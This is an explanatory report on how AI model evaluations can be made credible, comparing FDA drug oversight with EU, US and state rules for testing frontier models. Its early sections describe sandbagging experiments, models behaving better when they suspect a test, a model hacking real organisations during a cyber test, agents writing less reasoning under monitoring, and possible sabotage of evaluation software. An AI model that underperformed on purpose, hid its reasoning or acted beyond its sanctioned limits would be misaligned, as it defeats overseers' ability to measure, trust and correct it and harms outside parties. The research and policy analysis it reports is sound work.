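A model might also deliberately hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, states that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to. AISI had no evidence at that time of models trying to do so spontaneously. A dishonest developer could also train a model to sandbag.

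In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators would notice that a model had been made to underperform. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password, and their good results with the password proved that they still had the ability. The other three were not made to underperform, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the evaluators. Hofstätter and colleagues had used similar password-locked models earlier in 2025 to study how testers can recover hidden abilities.

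A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were underperforming. It had 160 person-hours for the first phase, about one working week for four people. The team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were underperforming and wrongly flagging the other three.

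In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It judged two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance.

Access to the models' internals did not solve the problem. A probe correctly flagged one of the underperforming models across many tests, but unusual behavior in models that were not underperforming also set off the probes, so the team had trouble deciding which signals to trust. Reading transcripts and changing prompts failed to expose models that the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model, because their wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes.

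Training on one correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It also improved some models that had not been sandbagging, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had hidden its ability. An evaluator who only needs to know how dangerous a model is may not have to determine whether it was sandbagging, because the score after training is the relevant one either way.

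However, the training worked only when the examples came from the same kind of task, and training the models not to refuse didn't work. This would make some dangerous abilities difficult to test, since an evaluator would need correct demonstrations of the ability being tested. The blue team got its demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, but evaluators of the strongest model would have to write them by hand.

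The experiment used ten models, including five from a practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often evaluators would succeed. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. On the other hand, the red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A real model could be easier to catch if it planned its failures in its chain of thought.

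Models can also affect their test scores by altering the software that tests them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, points out that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the software that tested them. A model with bad intentions could sabotage that software and leave the evaluator with a low score and an innocent-looking transcript.

### Models that suspect a test

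Test awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, according to 凤凰网科技.

That figure measures how often the question came up, not how often the model believed it was in a test or acted differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to check whether it treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no indication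 of how large the changes were or whether they made the model look better or worse.

An experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from one obvious trap and a few days' work. But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated on a less artificial programming task with exploitable flaws, so a test made up of obvious traps might make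 the model look more honest than it is.

Test awareness can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access enabled and Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

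*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI staff recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but the reasons it gave were invalid. The attacks can't be dismissed as a misunderstanding, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

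Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A lower rate of bad behaviour fits both explanations, so more runs of the same test would not settle the disagreement.

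### What the chain of thought adds

An evaluator who sees only a failed answer cannot tell why the model failed. The raw chain of thought may show that the model did not know how to continue, that it decided not to help, or that it suspected a test and held back. Charnock and colleagues note that this information helps distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit on ability. According to IAPS, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning.

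But a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can do this may also be able to decide how to respond to a test without writing about it.

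AISI also asked models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the experiment does not show how often they would leave things out in normal use.

Some models also react to the possibility that someone is reading. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A model may have suspected a test even if its transcript contains no such remark. The International Network gives the same warning and says that measuring unspoken awareness is an open research problem.

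AISI still considers monitoring a model's chain of thought useful, particularly when bad behaviour is hard to conceal or requires a lot of reasoning. Monitoring is therefore more likely to reveal a long, complicated break-in than a deliberate wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

### How far blinding carries over

Patients' hopes and fears still affect how they feel in a blinded drug trial, but blinding should spread those effects about equally over both groups, so the comparison remains fair.

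This protects a comparison within a trial, but it does not make patients behave as they would at home. For example, they may take their pills more reliably because a nurse will count them. AI evaluators want to know how a model behaves outside a test, so they would have to hide the test itself.

The people testing a model can still be blinded, as they are in drug trials. A grader judging a model's attempted break-in does not need to know which company made the model or whether its safeguards were on. In the sandbagging study, the blue team did not know which models were underperforming, and some methods looked promising only afterwards, once the researchers knew which ones were. Taylor and colleagues caution that these later results are not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the blinded exercise. Thomas Marciniak's review of the RECORD trial had a similar weakness.

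Evaluators can make a test harder for the model to recognise by using realistic tasks and networks, but realism can conflict with safety. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders, but an isolated network may give the model another clue that it is being tested.

They can also borrow the idea of a control group, as peralice did, and tell the model in half of the runs that it is in a test. The comparison becomes less informative as models grow more suspicious. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it already suspects a test in 96% of the runs where it is told nothing, it will misbehave in about 2.7% of those runs, compared with 2.0% of the runs where it is told. An evaluator would need about 7,000 runs of each kind for a good chance of detecting that difference. The evaluator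 might then conclude that test awareness hardly matters, although the model misbehaves ten times as often when it suspects nothing.

Records of the model's everyday use would give a better comparison, because most users are not testing it. Before release, those records come mainly from the developer's staff, and the developer decides whether an evaluator can see them.

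## Who can compel access and publish the findings

By law, a drug company that withholds trial records from the FDA risks losing the right to sell the drug. AI evaluators mostly rely on contracts instead, and a developer can keep its records of internal use from them and still release the model.

### The FDA's legal powers

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the company must supply the evidence that the drug is safe and effective. The drug stays off the market if that evidence is missing or unclear.

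The agency therefore seldom needs a court order to get data. It can refuse to accept an incomplete application, and the review does not start until the company fixes it. After a full review, it can send a complete response letter, which lists the reasons it will not approve the drug in its present form. If a drug would earn $1 million a day, a six-month delay over missing patient records would cost the company about $180 million, far more than sending the records.

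Anyone who refuses to let FDA inspectors in, or to let them copy records they are legally entitled to, commits a federal crime punishable by up to a year in prison for a first offence. If a factory's owner delays, limits or refuses an inspection, the drugs made there legally count as adulterated, whatever their quality, and nobody may sell them. The FDA can also move to withdraw an approved drug if its maker refuses access to required records. When a company has submitted false data, the agency can stop reviewing the company's applications until it knows which data are reliable.

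The Ketek case shows that an agency can have all these powers and still act slowly. But Ketek's maker could not have kept FDA inspectors out of the Alabama clinic or stopped the agency from using what they found.

### What the FDA publishes and what it keeps

When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish its review file within 30 days. The file includes the reviewers' assessments and a summary of how the agency reached its decision, including any disagreements. If the FDA consults outside advisers, it publishes the briefing papers before the meeting. Turner and colleagues needed such reviews to compare antidepressant trials with journal articles.

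Until 2025 the FDA kept most of its rejection letters secret, so the public learned about a rejection from the company, if at all. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these letters, called complete response letters, with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 statements about what was wrong with the applications, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%. For 11 of the letters, the company issued no press release.

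In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 of these letters, all for products it had later approved. That September it added 89 more, including letters about products it had not approved, and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. It still removes trade secrets and personal details.

Patient-level data mostly stay inside the FDA, because the law protects companies' confidential information and patients' privacy. Some companies share data with researchers through platforms such as Vivli, but the company or a review panel decides who gets access. An outsider can usually read why an FDA statistician objected to an analysis but cannot rerun it.

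The public therefore has to trust the FDA's check. It has reasonable grounds to do so, because the reviewers do not work for the sponsor and the sponsor cannot rewrite their conclusions. A reader who distrusts the government as much as the company has less reason to trust it.

### What the law requires of AI developers

As of December 2026, the European Union has a general legal power to demand access to an advanced AI model, and the United States does not. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also let regulators inspect services and require providers to explain their training data and algorithms. The table compares the EU and US rules.

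| | Can officials demand access to a model? | Must outsiders test it? | Who has to publish results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, with fines for refusal | Companies that signed the code of practice must arrange it, with exceptions | The Commission has no set duty; signatories publish summaries where needed to reduce risk |
| US federal government | No general power; testing is voluntary | No, but six companies have promised to hire auditors | Nobody |
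| California | No | No, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part | The developer, in summary |
| New York, from 2027 | No | No, with similar disclosure rules | The developer, in summary |

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could harm people on a large scale. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher limit applies.

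Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all fifty attempts at the practice break-in, and the European Commission's AI Office doubts it. The office would normally start by requesting information, which could include the fifty transcripts. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, the office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. *Article 92*, the provision that creates this power, also lets the office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The request for access must state the reason, the deadline and the fine for refusing.

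The Act mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools", which left room for a long legal fight over what developers must give access to. The European Commission answered most of that question in July with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation lists access to the model's weights, to the infrastructure that hosts it, and to the system's internal state, which evaluators may inspect and change while they use the model. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

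The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This protects secret test questions from developers who might use the logs to prepare. But the same logs help a developer notice if someone is stealing the model, so the Commission would have to provide good security of its own in their place.

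On paper, this is deeper access than most of METR's contracts have provided, and a developer that refuses it risks a fine. But unlike a drug company, which must wait for FDA approval before selling a drug, an AI developer can release a model without waiting for an evaluation. The Commission has to pick a model and justify its request for access. It can block a model as an urgent measure before formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggests that the developer has broken the Act.

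The Commission also has few people to do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff. Even the FDA's understaffed inspection programme for clinical research had almost three times as many inspectors in 2023.

### The first European test of these powers

The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is hard to tell whether the exemption covers the Hugging Face break-in, because most of the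 agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI did not mean to test on real companies.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that by late November the Commission had requested more information from both companies, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

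In an open letter to EU leaders, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including test results and the amount of computing power used. A request for information can reveal inconsistent answers, but the Commission will need the records or the model to detect answers that are consistent but wrong.

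### What Europeans would learn from an evaluation

The regulation has detailed rules on protecting business secrets but none that requires the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute criticised this gap in the draft and asked for a published summary of each evaluation with trade secrets removed (*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). Without one, Uuk argued, journalists, civil society and the European Parliament could not judge how well the Commission was enforcing the law.

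The final text did not add that duty. It does not prevent the Commission from publishing a summary that contains no secrets, and during enforcement proceedings the Commission can disclose information that a company calls confidential if there is an overriding interest. A developer that objects gets a reasoned decision and at least a week before disclosure. Whether the public learns anything will depend on what the Commission chooses to publish. The EU could get better access to a model than any outside evaluator has had and still publish less about it than the FDA does about an approved drug.

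Uuk also asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk. The regulation sets no minimum length. An access decision must include a deadline for the developer to provide access, but the Commission decides how long the evaluation lasts.

Another dispute concerned the independence of the Commission's outside experts. When judging this, the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, management, staff or resources. The European Medicines Agency looks back three years for jobs in the drug industry. Uuk noted that the draft's criteria left out research funding, seats on advisory boards and free computing, all common ways for AI companies to support outside researchers. The final version requires experts to declare their interests, which the draft did not, and the Commission can dismiss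 an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt.

Uuk also wanted looser rules until August 2028, because so few people outside AI companies are qualified. Until then, people could move straight from an AI company into evaluation, with no restrictions based on their old job. They would have to give up their current ties and could not take a job with a developer for a year after the appointment. That seems a sensible compromise. An expert who helped build the models will know where to look for problems, and the prospect of a future job is a stronger reason to write a favorable report than a past job is. Someone worried about concealment might still object to a former employee judging the company's latest model a month after leaving.

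### The code of practice

Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out in 2025. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to companies whose models carry systemic risk. It provides for repeated evaluation throughout a model's life, not only before release.

Signatories to the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip outside evaluation if it has shown that its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it made reasonable efforts and could not find an evaluator. Under the code, 20 business days is an appropriate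 period for most evaluations, but an evaluator who gets only eight cannot use the code to make the developer grant more.

The code gives outsiders more freedom after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories should give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including ones with minimal safeguards. They should not take legal or technical action against good-faith testers who handle data responsibly, do not endanger the public and follow the disclosure rules. They may delay publication of a tester's findings by no more than 30 business days, unless the findings would raise a systemic risk. An independent researcher could therefore have a clearer path to publication than an expert working for the Commission, but would be testing a model that customers already use.

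### Voluntary testing in the United States

American officials rely on agreements to get access. The executive order of June 2026 calls on the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" (quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). The order led to a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it.

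In *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, the blogger Goryachev (2026) described the framework's reported terms after officials reviewed them with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. Under these terms, companies can submit a model for confidential government testing up to 30 days before release. Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, so even the longest testing period would barely exceed the one in the EU's code. The threshold for which models qualify is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether an untested model fell below it or its developer chose not to submit it.

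On 9 September a coalition asked President Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). CBS News (2026) reported the next day that the framework was still unpublished. There are good reasons to keep some details of a security test, such as the questions, secret, but they do not apply to the length of the test, the records that testers may see or the rules for reporting results.

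Later that month, President Trump and six companies signed what the White House calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

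The companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines in December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to form internal safety teams, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

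Oddly, each company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for having standards to audit. An early start could help if the auditor can criticise the standards while the company is writing them. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging its own advice, which could compromise the audit. The published commitments do not specify which records, staff or models an auditor may see.

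An audit of controls also differs from a test of a model. An auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for testing hacking skills, that staff followed it and that a manager signed the result, without running the practice break-in. That would be useful evidence about whether the company does what it promises, but it would not reveal that the test was too easy.

### California and New York

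Two states have passed laws on advanced models, and neither requires a developer to let outsiders test one. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

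SB 53 gives attestations some weight because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold. Enforcement could be difficult, since the state receives summaries and would need another source, such as a whistleblower, to learn that one was false. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and for now they may be the state's best means of checking what companies write.

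In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the state amended it to follow California's approach closely, including on outside evaluators. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, which could eventually develop the expertise to ask for more.

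### Is the US testing centre independent?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the federal government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a technical agency inside the Commerce Department. Whether CAISI can work independently of the White House is disputed.

One reason to doubt the centre's independence is that the Biden administration created it in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, without a law that fixed its duties or protected its staff. In June 2025 the Trump administration changed its name and mission, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used regulation "under the guise of national security". An administration that can change the centre's mission that easily could also discourage awkward findings.

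The FDA is also in the executive branch, and the president can dismiss its commissioner. But it has more protection from political interference because the law defines what it must decide, companies can challenge its decisions in court, and it publishes its reviewers' assessments after an approval. If a political appointee overrules the reviewers, there is a record of it. CAISI has no equivalent duty to publish its staff's assessments, so a reader would struggle to tell whether anyone had changed them.

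The centre's work on Chinese models is a partial answer to its critics. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and less secure than leading American ones. The result suited an administration that wants American AI to win customers abroad, and Lutnick used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so a researcher who suspected bias could run similar tests. Outside researchers can't do that for an unreleased American model that the centre tests in confidence.

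The White House can also pressure companies with tools such as the export controls it used on two Anthropic models. A concealment skeptic may fear that officials will bury a bad result for a favoured company, while a hype skeptic may fear that they will exaggerate one to punish a company they dislike. Publishing the methods and results and letting a second body check the transcripts would help with both worries.

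### What contracts do in place of law

Most outside evaluators have no legal right to access, so what they can see and publish depends on their contract with the company. They usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement first. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, warned that these agreements can limit what evaluators share with the public, and therefore how much their work helps hold companies accountable.

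A second common term lets the developer review the report before publication. The term may only allow the developer to correct errors and remove secrets, or it may also allow the developer to block conclusions. Readers cannot tell which unless the evaluator is free to describe the term.

Suppose outsiders test ten models and find a serious problem in three. If the developers block two of those three reports, the public sees eight reports, only one of which describes a serious problem. The rate of serious problems then appears to be one in eight instead of three in ten, even if every published report is accurate. A public list of evaluations and their start dates would show that two reports were missing.

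Developers can withdraw access from some evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had no legal power to insist on testing Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. An evaluator whose staff, funding and reputation depend on testing the next model therefore has a reason to word criticism gently, even if nobody threatens it. METR has acknowledged this pressure.

Contracts do have advantages over legislation. A developer and an evaluator can agree on unusual access in days, as happened after the Hugging Face break-in, and they can try arrangements that no legislator has thought of. But a contract covers only the companies willing to sign it. A law could make the best contract terms, such as METR's right to disclose redactions, a minimum requirement.

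### The argument over binding rules

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require developers of the most advanced models to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan a developer that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

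Evaluators inside a company would know more about which tests its staff had run and which results they had argued about, so the company would find it harder to show them only selected results. The power to block training is more like the FDA's power to stop a trial before the first patient takes a dose than its power to approve a finished drug. Blocking training suits a technology that can do damage inside the company, but officials would have to judge the danger of a model that does not exist yet, with much weaker evidence than the FDA has when it reviews a drug.

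Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the presidential adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for rules or regulators that end up serving the industry they are supposed to control. Besides the cost to small competitors, a company that helps write the rules may favour requirements it already meets, and Anthropic already has METR staff working inside it.

Sacks's charge is plausible as an explanation of Anthropic's motive, but it does not show whether the access would make test results more reliable. A power to block training would also apply to Anthropic's own models, which are among the most capable and so among the most likely to trigger it. Legislators could exempt small developers, as California does with its revenue threshold, and have the government choose the evaluators instead of the companies. If Anthropic opposed those changes, Sacks's objection would be much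 stronger.

Auditors, who have a commercial interest, also want rules. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could fulfil the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's examples are a firm that assesses safety controls it helped to design and a narrow audit that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

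Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties to the developer before they start, use defined criteria, submit to independent quality review and state what they left out. An auditor at another firm, A-LIGN, argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Strict qualifications would also keep out some of these firms' competitors, possibly including small research groups that know AI models well but have little knowledge of corporate auditing. Desai acknowledges that the work needs both kinds of expertise, and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

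## What minimum access would make AI test results credible

Even a qualified auditor with no conflicts of interest can reach the wrong conclusion if the company chooses what the auditor sees. Evaluators, policy researchers, government institutes and AI companies have each published a document on how outside testing should work. They agree on much of what an evaluator needs and differ mainly in how much they would let the developer decide.

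### Four documents on outside testing

AEF-1 is the evaluators' own set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum published it in 2025, and the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions. The forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works.

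*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for credible results. Evaluators must be able to put their own questions to the model and, ideally, examine its internals. They need enough computing power to follow up on unexpected results, enough time for a thorough assessment, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. Developers and evaluators can still disagree about what counts as enough, for example when a developer offers a week and an evaluator wants a month.

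SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the conditions. It requests model versions without filters or safety training, discloses which versions it used and for how long, and tells readers if its access was too limited to judge a risk. A developer can ask SecureBio to redact confidential business information but cannot use redactions to hide a bad result. SecureBio also says whether a redaction affects its conclusions.

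Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which rate how far readers can rely on an audit of a whole company. At higher levels, auditors get more access and time, and depend less on what the company tells them. The cost estimates in the table are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | Main evidence | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, chain of thought, company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any intentional concealment |
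| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of test logs, incident information, staff interviews | Cherry-picked results; sloppy practice | Long-running concealment; problems outside the samples |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs the company did not disclose | Extremely sophisticated deception |
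| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

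They say current practice reaches level 1 at most. Auditors at that level take the company's statements largely at face value, so a developer that ran 20 versions of the practice break-in and published only the most convenient one would probably pass. At level 2, auditors see samples of the test logs and repeat some of the company's tests, so they have a reasonable chance of noticing the 19 unpublished versions.

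The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which UK AISI describes as the network's first best-practice document, is about the quality of the evaluator's own work. Under it, evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start, record every change to the setup and the reason for it, and check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample. The guidance covers automated tests of ability, but not attacks on safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies or the interpretation of results. No chapter covers what a developer has to provide, so evaluators could follow all of the advice and still be given only three days of access and the wrong version of the model.

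The Frontier Model Forum represents leading AI developers. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices that member companies follow or are considering, without prescribing any of them. Outsiders may confirm the developer's tests, examine the same claim with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. An assessor who repeats a test may need a nearly identical model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, while one who brings their own tests may need only a representative version of the model. In every case, the forum wants assessors to get "only the minimum information necessary", and it lets the developer decide when to involve them and how deeply they look.

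Brundage and colleagues would make it much harder for developers to refuse access. They want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses without a good reason, as established standards for financial auditors already provide.

### Nine conditions for a credible result

The conditions in the next table are a synthesis of these four documents and the FDA's practice, not a published standard. They apply to a developer's claim about a model's dangerous ability, such as that it failed all fifty attempts at the practice break-in.

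| Condition | Doubt it addresses | Who has the doubt | Main cost | Cheaper substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A log of all relevant test runs | The developer published only the results that suited it | Both skeptics | Engineers' time | A list of tests and run counts, with spot checks |
| Transcripts of the developer's tests | A "failure" was a refusal or a broken tool, or a "success" came from hints | Both skeptics | Removing dangerous details | A random sample that the evaluator draws |
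| The release checkpoint and a version without refusals | Refusals hid an ability | The concealment skeptic | Someone could misuse the unrestricted version | Staff run the evaluator's prompts while the evaluator watches |
| Raw chain of thought | The model held back or suspected a test | Mainly the concealment skeptic | Leaked reasoning could help competitors | Reading it on the developer's premises |
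| Control over elicitation | The testers tried too little or helped too much | Both skeptics | Computing and skilled staff | An agreed setup, plus some runs that the evaluator designs |
| About a month for a substantially new model | The evaluator had no time to repair and repeat a test | Mainly the concealment skeptic | A possible delay to the release | Early versions during training, then a week with the final one |
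| Proof that the tested and released models match | The results describe a different model | Both skeptics | Little, if the developer keeps fingerprints of its files | Comparing the two models' answers |
| Inspection of original records | The developer altered or left out evidence | Mainly the concealment skeptic | Security measures and staff time | Private interviews and a random sample of logs |
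| Freedom to publish | The developer blocked or reshaped the findings | Both skeptics | Accidental disclosure of secrets | Redaction of secrets only, with a note on whether it affects the conclusions |

Some substitutes are much weaker than what they replace. Staff who run an evaluator's prompts could change a setting without the evaluator noticing, and an interviewed employee may not know about a missing test.

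A random sample of transcripts, on the other hand, loses very little. Suppose the log lists 1,000 runs and the developer has marked 50 of them wrongly, for instance by counting a broken tool as a failure. If the evaluator draws 59 runs at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

A single error in the sampled runs would justify asking for more runs. The sample is reliable only if the developer hands over the complete log before learning which runs the evaluator wants to see. Otherwise, the developer could remove unfavorable runs first.

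The matching condition is needed because one model name can cover more than one version. In August, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI distinguished the two by month in its safety documentation, but a customer who knew only the name could not tell which test results applied.

If the evaluator cannot compare the files' fingerprints, it can look for differences between the tested and released versions in their answers. Brundage and colleagues call these answer patterns statistical signatures. Suppose the tested version answers a harmless question with "yes" 70% of the time and the released version does so 60% of the time. If the evaluator asks each version 500 times, it will get about 350 and 300 such answers, a gap more than three times the typical variation from chance. Similar answers are weaker evidence that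 the versions are the same, because two versions may agree on the evaluator's questions and differ on others.

To control elicitation, evaluators need to run the model as well as write the questions. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 joint test of AI agents by the international network of government institutes. Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. The tasks were a real contribution, but if the Kenyan researchers could not run the models, they had no way to try a better prompt when a model failed.

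Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects. Researchers who controlled a test's design but not its computing, funding and model access had at most partial independence. The sample is small, and the ratings are Adan and colleagues' own judgments, based on public documents. The same problem can affect an evaluator in California who relies on free computing from the developer, since the developer can withdraw it.

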